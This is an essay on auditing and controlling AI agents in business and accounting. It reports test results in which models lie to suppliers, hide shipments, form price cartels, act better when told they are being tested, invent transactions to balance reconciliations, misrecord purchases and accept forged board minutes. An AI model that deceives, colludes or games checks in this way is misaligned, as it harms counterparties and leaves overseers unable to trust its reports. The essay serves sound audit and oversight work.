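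Under its instructions, the agent's primary goal is to maximize profits and its bank balance, and it will be "judged solely on" that balance after one year. The passage that sets this goal doesn't mention honesty or the law. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports blunter wording from the February 2026 test, in which the agent was to do "whatever it takes" to maximize the balance. An employee given these instructions might reasonably ask what misconduct the company would overlook.

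In September 2026, Andon Labs compared three new models with earlier ones. The new models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. Each ran the business alone six times, and the three then played in four arena games together. The table combines the average balance from the solo runs with the conduct described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

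| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw; did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds; did not collude |
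| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds; considered and rejected collusion about thirty times |

Models often recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This test is sensible, and stricter than any that most companies could apply to a human buyer.

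Some of the lies were elaborate. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 sent a new supplier a list of prices that it claimed its previous distributor had charged "for months". Every price was between 78% and 80% of what it had paid, and the model had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested but not received. The competing supplier matched the false price.

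Grok 4.7 went further and wrote in its notes, as a policy, that it should conceal its duplicate shipments. Agents on long tasks rely on such notes to carry decisions forward, so Grok had in effect written itself a bad code of conduct. A company that locks the agent's prompt but never reads its notes would miss the policy.

At a listed company, some of this conduct would affect the financial statements. If a supplier ships an order twice, the company has to return the extra goods or record that it owes money for them, and an agent that hides the shipment from the supplier may also keep it out of the ledger. Refusing refunds that customers are entitled to can leave the company's liabilities too low. A price cartel can lead to fines and lawsuits that nobody in finance would know to provide for. But the invented soda price would leave the books accurate, because the invoice would show the price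 the supplier had agreed to, so controls over financial reporting could all work without detecting it.

### Conduct that changes with the version

GPT-6 Astra made the most money in this simulation and never lied, so an agent didn't have to cheat to do well under this kind of pressure. A company that finds its agent lying to suppliers therefore has a reason to try another model before it accepts the lies as an unavoidable part of automation.

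The Claude models' record is more troubling for anyone who wants to rely on a model's disposition. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 falsely told a customer that it had processed a refund. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the model steered competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. The models' behavior had improved by May. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found only price-fixing in Opus 4.8, and less of it than in earlier models, though Opus 4.8 also earned less.

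The improvement didn't last. In June, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 again lied to a supplier about a competing quote. It also planned to control a rival's supply by making the rival depend on it for stock, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations that Andon Labs uses internally. The next model, Opus 5, also formed cartels. Opus 5.5, which followed it, refused to collude but still lied to suppliers.

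OpenAI's models moved in the other direction. Andon Labs had cited earlier GPT models for scoring well without misconduct, but GPT-6 Sol was the first one it had seen lie to suppliers. When a company moves to a new version of a model, what it learned about the old version's honesty is a weak guide to the new one's.

Opus 5.5 refused to fix prices but made up a price history, which also suggests that integrity in a model isn't one trait. An auditor who tested only for collusion would have given it a clean report, so each clause of a code of conduct needs its own test.

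Developers' own tests can give quite different results. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarizes technology news, notes that Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models only days before a report of the model's collusion appeared. Both findings may be right. A developer's audit covers many situations, most of them without a year's profit at stake, while Vending-Bench concentrates on one where dishonesty raises profit. The manufacturer can't predict from an audit's average how an agent will treat suppliers in the last week of a bad quarter.

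All these figures come from Andon Labs, which also chose the examples. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* uses results from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so it isn't an independent check. The figures also rest on few runs per model. The findings are good evidence that current models sometimes lie in business dealings, but much weaker evidence of how often they do.

### Whether a simulation tests anything

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cautions that the result comes from a simulation and doesn't prove that Opus 5 would act the same way in a live business. One could also object that an agent given $500, a vending machine and instructions to maximize one number might reasonably treat the task as a game. People who bluff at poker aren't necessarily dishonest at work, and nobody lost money when Opus 5.5 made up its soda prices.

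I think this objection is right about the size of the numbers but wrong about their relevance. An agent can judge whether a supplier is real only from text. If it behaves worse when it believes nothing is at stake, its honesty at work depends on never mistaking real work for a game. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic's constitution that says Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and that it is prudent to act as if the consequences may be real. An agent that cheats because it thinks the supplier is fictional has therefore broken its developer's code, whatever we think of the harm.

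The newest models make it possible to test whether that clause constrains agents. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post by peralice (2026) on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which models were given a task with a tempting shortcut. In some attempts, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Adding this line reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% of attempts to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

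The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added line may also have worked partly as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome. Still, Fable 5.2 doesn't seem to have followed the clause about consistency on this task, since it behaved far better when told of the test. On the wider set of tests that peralice's group runs, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5.5. But when peralice looked closely at some of the cheating attempts, they found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. It also exploited flaws in a separate programming task that wasn't designed as a trap.

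Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. According to cheema, Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internal workings review transcripts from its behavioral audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the investigator linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. An auditor would most want to know whether this awareness made the behavior better or worse, and by how much, but cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't show this.

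We can't assume that an agent will always behave better when it recognizes a test. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation but still lied and colluded. Fable 5.2 became timid instead. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese press report, relays Andon Labs' account that the model recognized Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper about it. The model thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customer complaints were exam questions, and it suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, haggled weakly and ranked twelfth.

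Real suppliers also go bankrupt and real customers also complain, so an agent this suspicious might treat a genuine complaint at the manufacturer as a test. Nobody has shown what it would do next. Role-play would make a simulation overstate misconduct, but an agent's recognition that it is being tested can make the simulation understate it, and readers can't tell from a single score which effect was larger.

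Auditors know a version of this problem, since employees also behave better when the auditor is in the room. Auditors usually respond by arriving unannounced and examining work done before people knew of the audit. Both methods can be used with agents. The manufacturer could slip test invoices into the agent's ordinary queue, formatted like the others, and have someone remove the resulting entries before they affect the accounts. It could also search past emails for claims about prices and compare them with the purchase records. It should keep its test cases private, because a published test can end up in the next model's training data.

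### What an auditor could accept

An agent's signed acknowledgment of a code of conduct is no evidence of the integrity and ethical values that auditors are told to look for under AS 2201. A log showing that the code was in the agent's instructions on a given date is slightly better because it proves the code was delivered, which is all a human clerk's signature proved on its own.

An auditor may learn more from the rest of the agent's instructions, mostly about management. Pressure on a clerk often comes in a conversation that nobody records, but pressure on an agent has to be written down somewhere, and an auditor can read it. If a company tells its agent that only the bank balance counts, the instruction is direct evidence of the values the company has communicated, whether or not the agent ever lies.

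A code of conduct is easiest to test when it takes the form of permissions. The auditor can try to make the agent exceed its posting limit and see whether the software stops it. For conduct that software can't block, the best available evidence is measured compliance over many trials. COSO suggests simulated adversarial exercises, and KPMG recommends testing edge cases as well as expected ones.

A small number of trials can't rule out frequent breaches. If an agent shows no breach in six independent runs, its breach rate could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 independent runs without a breach, that limit falls to about 1%. If the manufacturer's agent handles 2,000 invoices a year on which a false entry would be convenient, a 1% breach rate would still mean twenty false entries. Other controls have to catch those entries, or the company has to show that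 the entries couldn't be material in total.

This arithmetic holds only if the agent behaves at work as it did in the trials. At Fable 5.2's rates on peralice's task, an auditor who announced the test would measure 7% when the true rate was 34%, and more trials would only make the wrong figure more precise. So the auditor would want to know how the company disguised its tests, whether it defined a breach beforehand, and whether it repeated the tests after the last change of model or instructions.

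COSO expects companies to move from pass-or-fail tests toward tolerance ranges for AI systems, with examples such as accuracy, bias and data leakage. Honesty toward suppliers and customers isn't among the examples. A tolerance range for honesty would be awkward to add, because no board would approve a code that allowed staff to lie to one supplier in a hundred. Employees have always lied some of the time, but nobody measured how often. Companies can measure how often an agent lies, and somebody then has to decide whether that rate is acceptable and sign for the decision.

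## Tone at the top when an AI manager oversees an AI shopkeeper

Accountants use "tone at the top" to mean what employees learn from their leaders' conduct about which behavior the company rewards or tolerates. Employees rely on it when no rule applies. Suppose the finance director at the invented manufacturer delays the December close by a day because one goods receipt is missing. The accounts-payable clerk learns that the director would rather close late than close with errors, and will probably remember that in March, when a credit note arrives that the policy manual doesn't cover. If the director had instead thanked the team for "finding a way" to close on time, the clerk would have learned the opposite.

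The PCAOB treats the control environment as an entity-level control, one that works across the company. According to paragraph .23 of AS 2201, some such controls have an "important, but indirect" effect on whether a company catches a misstatement. The director's tone won't stop a false invoice by itself, but it affects how carefully people carry out the checks that might.

The clerk learns this by watching the director over many months, which an AI agent can't do. Apart from its training, an agent can draw only on its context, the text it is working from at a given moment. This includes its instructions, targets and notes, as well as messages from anyone who can write to it. Leaders can set a tone for an agent only through this text, which customers and suppliers can also add to.

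Anthropic and Andon Labs tested this with real money in Project Vend, an office shop they set up. In the project's second phase, the agent running the shop reported to another agent.

### A shopkeeper eager to please

In the first phase, in 2025, a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator and some baskets of snacks. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Anthropic instructed it to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

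According to Anthropic, customers persuaded Claudius to issue numerous discount codes, and other customers then used those codes to bargain down prices it had already quoted. It gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold some at a loss. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. The shop lost money, and Ground News' *Here's What Happened when AI Was Put in Charge*, an aggregator's summary, puts the loss at nearly 20% of the shop's value in about a month.

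Correcting Claudius had little lasting effect. An employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A human clerk would probably remember such a conversation with a boss the following week, but Claudius had only its notes, because the shop's full history was too long to fit in its context.

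Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, that training was the strongest influence on the shop, and an instruction to make a profit did little to counter it.

### The AI chief executive

For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, gave it better tools, and added a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash. Andon Labs' founders told the podcast Latent Space that they had prompted Cash to put profit first because Claudius kept agreeing to give things away.

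Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back. Cash also told Claudius that every financial decision needed the chief executive's approval and that no price could have a margin below 50%. Cash ended one message with "Execute with discipline. Build the empire." In the same message, it told Claudius that the shop was $12,287.25 short of its $15,000 revenue target, although Cash's own figures give a gap of $12,350.80.

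After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it granted about eight for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part. Anthropic reports the number of concessions but not their value, so we can't tell whether customers got more or less out of the shop under Cash.

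Weeks with a loss became rare in the second phase, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened "in spite of the CEO". The cause is uncertain because the model and the tools improved over the same period, and the customers were getting tired of haggling.

Human managers also swap one concession for another. A sales manager told to reduce discounts may issue credit notes instead. At the manufacturer, credits granted in January on December's sales could leave December's revenue too high unless someone has allowed for them.

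Cash could also encourage bad ideas. An engineer proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions it would buy in January. Cash called the plan "Brilliant!" and drafted terms, then canceled the deal after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. A human shopkeeper whose boss responded like this would learn that the boss rewards clever deals without asking whether they are legal.

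### The forged board minutes

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal let Claudius run a vending operation in its newsroom for three weeks. Stern (2025) described the operation in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, which To Vima republished.

The Journal began with the older setup, which had no chief executive. Claudius followed its rules while only a handful of colleagues were in the chat, but it became easier to persuade once nearly 70 journalists could write to it. One reporter convinced it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. When a colleague then cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

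Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of the article, adds that a person had to approve orders at first. Later, Claudius could make single purchases of up to $80 on its own. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit failed to prevent it.

After a week, the newsroom switched to the newer model, with Cash in charge. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests. Then the reporter who had won Claudius over to communism produced a document describing the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's staff. She added fake minutes in which the board suspended both Cash's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the documents on to Cash, who discussed them with Claudius and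 accepted them, and everything became free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because so much text had built up in its context. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones its customers use. Both explanations may be right, but they leave out that Cash had only the text it was given to judge whether its board had really changed its mind. People fall for forged instructions too, but a human chief executive would know who sat on the board and could telephone one of them.

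An outsider who can forge a message from the top can change the tone for an agent in an afternoon. The approval process COSO calls for when prompts are changed guards against this only if the agent gives no special authority to any message that claims to come from the board but has not gone through that process.

### Whether a manager built on the same model can set a tone

Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. The two agents differed mainly in their instructions and the messages each had received.

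This difference had some effect. Cash turned down requests that Claudius wanted to grant, and in the newsroom it restored prices for a time. But the effect weakened as they talked. One of Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that Cash would begin as a tough boss who watched the margins, then agree to an exception when Claudius explained that a customer was in a difficult situation. After enough of these exchanges, the two largely agreed. The other founder's guess is that hours of conversation filled their contexts with each other's messages, and both drifted back to acting as the helpful assistants they were trained to be. On some nights they talked until morning and ended up exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

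Among people, influence is supposed to run mostly from boss to employee, because the employee wants the boss's approval and the boss controls the employee's pay. Claudius had no pay at stake and, judging by the founders' account, influenced Cash at least as much as Cash influenced it. Each exception may also have served as an example. If the stated rule is a 50% margin but the recent messages contain many approved exceptions, an agent reading them has good reason to expect another.

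Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a related test with newer models, in which groups of agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups had no set structure, some had assigned roles, and some had a chief executive agent that gave the others assignments. The structure made little difference, and all the games were bad. The test was about coordination rather than integrity, so it is weak evidence about tone, but it suggests that giving one agent a title doesn't give it much authority over the others.

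A manager agent would probably do better if it never received the shopkeeper's arguments for an exception. It could see only the item, its cost, the proposed price and the limit, and start each decision with an empty context so that a long conversation couldn't gradually change its decisions. But it would then be an approval check, and ordinary software could compare a price with a limit more reliably. Using a different model for the manager might also help, if the two models don't make the same mistakes.

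### What worked better than exhortation

Anthropic ranks a routine check among the most effective changes, commenting that "bureaucracy matters". When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to use its research tools to check the price and delivery time before quoting either. Its prices rose, its delivery estimates lengthened, and both became more realistic.

Other changes worked similarly. The inventory system always showed Claudius what it had paid for an item, and payment links let it collect money before ordering. Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person checked each purchase. A separate agent took over custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic credits the clear division of work for part of that success.

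The research step was itself an instruction in a prompt, so prompts can change what an agent does. Anthropic also says that better prompts reduced the unwise discounts. The instruction to look up the cost before quoting a price worked better than "Execute with discipline", probably because it told Claudius what to do and when. A reviewer can also check the log for the lookup, but not for discipline.

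A forged document can suspend a procedure that exists only in text, as happened in the newsroom when forged minutes suspended Cash's approval procedure. The manufacturer's rule against posting an invoice without a goods receipt is therefore safer as a block in the accounting system than as a line in the agent's instructions.

This evidence comes from one small business whose customers were trying to break it, which most suppliers don't do. Anthropic was also testing its own model and didn't try to isolate the effect of each change. The shop is good evidence that an AI manager can fail to restrain an AI worker, but we can't infer much from it about how often that would happen in an accounts department.

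### The shops of 2026

By mid-2026, the office shop was running on a newer Sonnet model, and the two agents had divided the work. Guests on Latent Space said that Cash took on new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests and no longer quoted such low prices. Claudius therefore had less need for a strict manager, probably largely because of the newer model.

Coordination was still a problem. Cash once told Claudius not to buy something because Cash would buy it, but Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until the order had gone through. Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders and that they would have to talk about its job. A human employee might have taken this threat seriously, but it did nothing to keep Claudius from making the same mistake again. A lock that let only one agent buy each item would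 have prevented it.

Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Andon Market launched in April as an experiment in giving AI responsibility for a whole business. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the company's shops and cafés use a lead agent with other agents under it for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Lukas Petersson, a founder, told Lichtenberg that the original vending machine now runs so well that he doubts people could do much better. Petersson has an interest in saying so and gave no figures. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate report under a headline saying the store had no customers and was losing money fast.

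AI agents may have become harder to fool with forged documents. About 25 Fortune journalists tested an Andon Labs agent called Vendo before a conference. One of them gave it a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff and described a request as officially sanctioned, and Vendo refused. But Vendo also refused requests for firearms and marijuana during the test, so it may have objected to the goods rather than doubted the letter. It also recorded some items as bought when it hadn't bought them, then ordered everything the night before the event.

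### What paragraph .25 still asks of human leaders

An AI manager has no philosophy or operating style in the sense of paragraph .25, so the auditor still has to assess those of the people above it. KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026) says responsibility for an agent's decisions stays with management and the board.

The targets these people set for agents can reveal a lot about their style. Suppose the manufacturer receives 10,000 invoices in December, and 500 of them have a missing receipt or a mismatch that a person should review. The finance director wants the payables agent to clear 98% of invoices without human help. That leaves room for 200 exceptions, so although nobody has told the agent to post doubtful invoices, it can hit the target only by clearing 300 that it should have sent to a person.

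A savings goal can have the same effect on the people who review the exceptions. If each exception takes half an hour, even the permitted 200 take 100 hours. A review team cut to two people has only 80 hours in a five-day close. The reviewers will hurry, or someone will ask the systems analyst to widen the agent's matching tolerance so that fewer exceptions reach them.

The auditor should ask what the agent does with items that are unfinished at a deadline. If it posts whatever is left at six o'clock on December 31, that shows management puts speed first. Holding those items and giving the controller a list for estimating what the company owes shows that management cares more about getting the accounts right.

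Paragraph .14 gives the auditor another reason to look at such settings, because it lists controls that reduce the incentives and pressures on management to falsify results among those that might address fraud. A director under pressure to report higher profits can pass that pressure on by changing a target. The auditor could compare the dates of such changes with the quarter-ends and ask who approved them. KPMG says that any move from approving an agent's actions beforehand to supervising them as they happen should be intentional and based on risk. A company that made this move in the last week of December, when the close was running late, would have trouble showing that it met either condition.

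Tone at the top still affects the agent through the people who configure it. If the director widened the matching tolerance the last time the agent missed its target, next December the analyst will remember that and may widen the tolerance again without being asked.

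## Competence tested by having agents close a company's books

Under Principle 4, a company should attract, develop and retain competent people. When the invented manufacturer hires an accounts-payable clerk, it can't see competence directly, so it looks for signs of it. A bookkeeping certificate shows that the applicant learned the rules and could apply them in an exam. A reference covers things exams don't test, such as whether the clerk asked when unsure. Ten years' experience shows that earlier employers kept the clerk on when they had many chances to dismiss them. Probation then lets the manufacturer watch the clerk work on its own invoices for three months, while the clerk is still easy to dismiss.

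These signs cover only part of the job, and the employer infers the rest. This usually works because people's abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can explain how to account for a lease can almost certainly copy an invoice number, and a clerk who codes freight bills correctly will probably manage customs bills too. An AI agent's abilities are much less correlated, so a good result on one task is weaker evidence about the next.

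### Good exam results, poor bookkeeping

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four sets of professional exams, including those for certified public accountants. Marc Eulerich and David Wood, who co-wrote that study, later helped write COSO's 2026 guidance. But when the accounting software company DualEntry tested models on accounting tasks in spring 2026, GPT-4 scored 19.8%, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Such a gap between exam results and performance on accounting tasks would be surprising in a certified accountant.

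A model's size and price are also poor evidence of its competence. In DualEntry's test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.6%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model from the same developer, scored 61.4%. A company choosing by reputation would have picked Opus, though the test setup may explain some of this result.

One of COSO's illustrative cases shows how narrow an AI's ability can be. A legal team used generative AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The AI was accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. A paralegal who can find the clause in a clean copy can usually also find it in a fax.

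An average score can hide this kind of weakness. Suppose the manufacturer tests its agent on 600 old invoices, 570 routine and 30 unusual. The agent gets 567 of the routine invoices right, but only 15 of the 30 unusual ones. Its overall score is 97%, which would be good for a clerk, but the company should not trust it with unusual invoices.

### A year of real books

In 2025, Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, a test that is closer to probation than to an exam. Models close a real company's books month by month, using a year of its financial data. The company sells software subscriptions and has millions of dollars in revenue. Penrose compared the models' balances with a certified public accountant's. Mistakes from one month stayed in the ledger and affected later ones.

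Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose as finding that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later, the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Some models couldn't close even one month, according to Lee in *AI In Accounting*, a summary published by an accounting firm.

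The models miscategorized some transactions. They also recorded some before they understood the source data, then had trouble undoing the entries. Lee adds that they struggled with accrual accounting, which records income when the company earns it and costs when it incurs them, and tended to fall back on recording cash as it came in and went out.

A made-up example shows how this last habit can produce a growing error. Suppose the manufacturer sells one $12,000 maintenance contract on the first of every month, and the customer pays for the year in advance. After one month, the company has earned $1,000 and still owes the customer $11,000 worth of service. An agent that books the whole payment as revenue leaves out that $11,000 liability. If it treats every contract this way, the missing liability is $30,000 by the end of March and $66,000 by the end of December. The error grows even though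 the agent is no worse at its job in December than in January. The bank reconciliation doesn't reveal the problem because the cash balance is correct.

A reconciliation compares two records that should agree, such as the ledger and the bank statement, and someone has to explain any difference. The models consistently passed the reconciliations Penrose required, even as their books went wrong. Penrose explained, as quoted in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, that a model could make the numbers agree by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones. Penrose had told the models "in no uncertain terms" not to do this. One reader noticed that a few models gave up instead of forcing the numbers to agree, and said they would be the ones to hire.

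Knowing when to stop and ask is part of a bookkeeper's competence, and an agent that reports an unexplained difference of $4,000 is more useful than one that hides it. Human bookkeepers also force balances to agree, often enough that accountants have a name for the result, a "plug". A supervisor who finds a plug usually knows to recheck that clerk's other reconciliations. The manufacturer should do the same with its agent, but it will find the plugs only if someone looks at the entries behind a balanced total.

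### What newer models have overtaken

AccountingBench tested models from 2025, and no newer run appears to be public, so its error rates are a poor guide to today's models. Models have since become better at categorizing individual transactions. In 2025, the accounting software company Digits tested 19 leading models on 17,792 real transactions from small businesses, and Public Accountant reports that no general-purpose model reached 70% accuracy. Digits now accepts that leading models can categorize transactions about as well as people, which is against its own interest because it sells a specialized alternative to those models.

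DualEntry's results support the same conclusion. ERP News reports that models reached over 90% accuracy on classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but did much worse on more complex workflows. No model scored above 80% overall in the spring. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026) reports that the best model in August still scored below 85%.

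Agents also seem to have become better at operating the software. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) found that agents struggled less with mathematics than with finding the right files, logging in and delivering the output to the right place. In July 2026, Benchek and colleagues had 74 failures by three leading models classified. None involved tool use, and most were failures of reasoning.

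Benchek and colleagues work for Mercor and Ramp, which built the benchmark together. The benchmark has 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, each at a month-end close. Accountants wrote the tasks and the grading criteria. Nine models tried every task eight times, and a separate language model graded the answers. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model got everything right on any attempt.

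These scores probably understate what agents can do in an ordinary month, because the benchmark's designers selected tasks on which three leading models had done badly. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 have also come out since. The individual mistakes are still informative. In one task, a model had to compare a law firm's record of costs paid on behalf of clients with the general ledger. Both balances were zero, so Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reported that they agreed. It corrected a $2,950 labeling error but missed $23,500 in contract attorneys' fees that the firm had wrongly recorded as its own expense. The model had retrieved the bills, but not the document that showed how to record them.

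In another task, Fable 5 treated a program director's report as the donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. An experienced nonprofit accountant would probably have asked to see the donor's letter.

Ranking models by their average score also hides which jobs each can do. Fable 5 fully solved 16 tasks that Muse Spark never did, while Muse Spark solved 18 that Fable 5 never did. Performance also depends on how much a company will spend. Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with a limit of $1 per task and 55.2% with a limit of $50. A finance director who cuts an agent's computing budget may therefore make it less competent, whereas budget cuts don't usually reduce a clerk's knowledge of accounting.

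*Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) provides the evidence closest to a company's own ledger. It had 12 models reconstruct 118 entries that seven real organizations had posted for crypto transactions. On each model's best of three attempts, the amounts matched 97.8% of the time, but the models found the account that mattered most only 56.3% of the time. A typical task offered 569 accounts, and the right choice could depend on who owned a wallet or which trading strategy a payment belonged to. Crypto accounting is unusually varied, so invoices may be easier for the manufacturer's agent.

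A new employee would also struggle with 569 unfamiliar accounts, but would learn the company's habits after a few months. An agent starts each task with only what the company gives it. None of the 2026 tests above follows one set of books for a year, so they don't show whether current models still accumulate errors as those in AccountingBench did.

### Agents managed like employees

Zafin, a Toronto company that makes software for banks, says it manages its agents much as it manages staff. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, AIOS. All six authors work for Zafin, including its chief technology officer, so they are reporting on their own product.

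Each agent has an identity in the same corporate directory as the staff, with a role and only the access that role needs. No agent uses a shared or anonymous account. People can review an agent's work when it takes on a task, has a plan or has a result, and the agent can pause to ask about anything ambiguous. AIOS also repeats a fixed set of tests on a schedule, which Zafin compares to regular performance evaluations.

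The system also has a version of experience. When an agent finishes a job successfully, it writes a short case study, which a person reviews before other agents can use it. At the manufacturer, a case study might explain that one supplier always bills freight separately. The review matters because an incorrect case study would mislead every agent that read it.

Zafin's measurements are much narrower, covering 49 requests for changes to two of its own software products. Developers estimated how much work AIOS had saved, and team leaders checked the estimates, which averaged 38% for one product and 76% for the other. People had to step in an average of 2.9 times per request, usually to steer or clarify the work.

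Zafin reports that its controls stayed intact, but gives no results from the performance evaluations and no count of how often agents tried to exceed their roles. It also acknowledges that it didn't measure code quality. The study is therefore evidence that a company can run agents this way and believe it saves effort. It doesn't show that the agents were competent, and none of the work was bookkeeping.

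Counting interventions is still useful to the manufacturer. If the payables agent gets help with 12 of every hundred invoices in its first month and 4 in its sixth, that might justify giving it more authority. The manufacturer would first have to check that the agent hadn't stopped asking for help it still needed.

### Hiring an agent

The manufacturer can use last year's invoices to test an agent before putting it to work. Khattab and colleagues gave their models the evidence behind each transaction, the complete list of accounts and the history of similar postings, and withheld only the entry itself. The manufacturer could do the same, but it should also hide anything recorded later, because a correction posted in February would reveal the correct entry for December.

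Old entries show what the company did, which isn't always what it should have done. An experienced accountant should therefore review each disagreement before counting it against the agent, and will probably find a few of the former clerk's mistakes. The test should include far more unusual invoices than a random sample would, and the company should report the results separately for each kind of invoice. AccountingBench suggests also having the agent work through several months in a row without anyone cleaning up the ledger in between.

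Past records may contain few documents that contradict each other, so the company may have to create some. *FinBalance* (2026) describes a generator that creates them for invented businesses. Accountants define the scenarios and 23 types of inconsistency, and ordinary software assembles the documents and works out the correct entries. The manufacturer could add a reconciliation that can't balance with the documents provided. An agent would pass if it reported the problem and fail if it produced a balanced total.

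After the trial, the agent goes on probation for its first months. COSO's 2026 guidance distinguishes between relying on an AI system and merely using it. A company is relying on the AI if the AI matches entries to documents and a manager approves them by looking only at its output. If the owner of the control repeats the matching for all the items or a sample, the company is only using the AI. During probation, the manufacturer would want to use the agent without relying on it, by having a clerk code the same invoices independently.

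A clerk who passes probation usually gets the whole job, but an agent should get it one piece at a time, because an agent that handles small, repeat invoices from established suppliers well may still handle construction bills badly. Those small invoices might be a good place to start. Clear instructions help too. The wealth-management study found that agents were generally more accurate when the brief spelled out the steps and left them less freedom.

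The company should repeat the trial when the model, the agent's instructions or the suppliers' documents change. In one of COSO's examples, a company whose expense-monitoring model falls below a set accuracy has to retrain it, and people must test the new version alongside the old one before it goes live. Management should also set a threshold in advance for dismissing an agent. If the manufacturer dismisses one of five clerks, the other four carry on, but suspending the only payables agent stops all of its work at once. Somebody must therefore be able to post the invoices by hand until there is a replacement.

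### Keeping a competent agent

The manufacturer can try to keep a good clerk by offering more money or a better job. A vendor retiring a model won't keep it available because one customer offers to pay more, although a company can try to negotiate for notice in its contract. The audit committee should at least know the retirement date, as Uniqus Consultech recommends, because a model withdrawn in mid-December would force the company to test a replacement during its busiest weeks.

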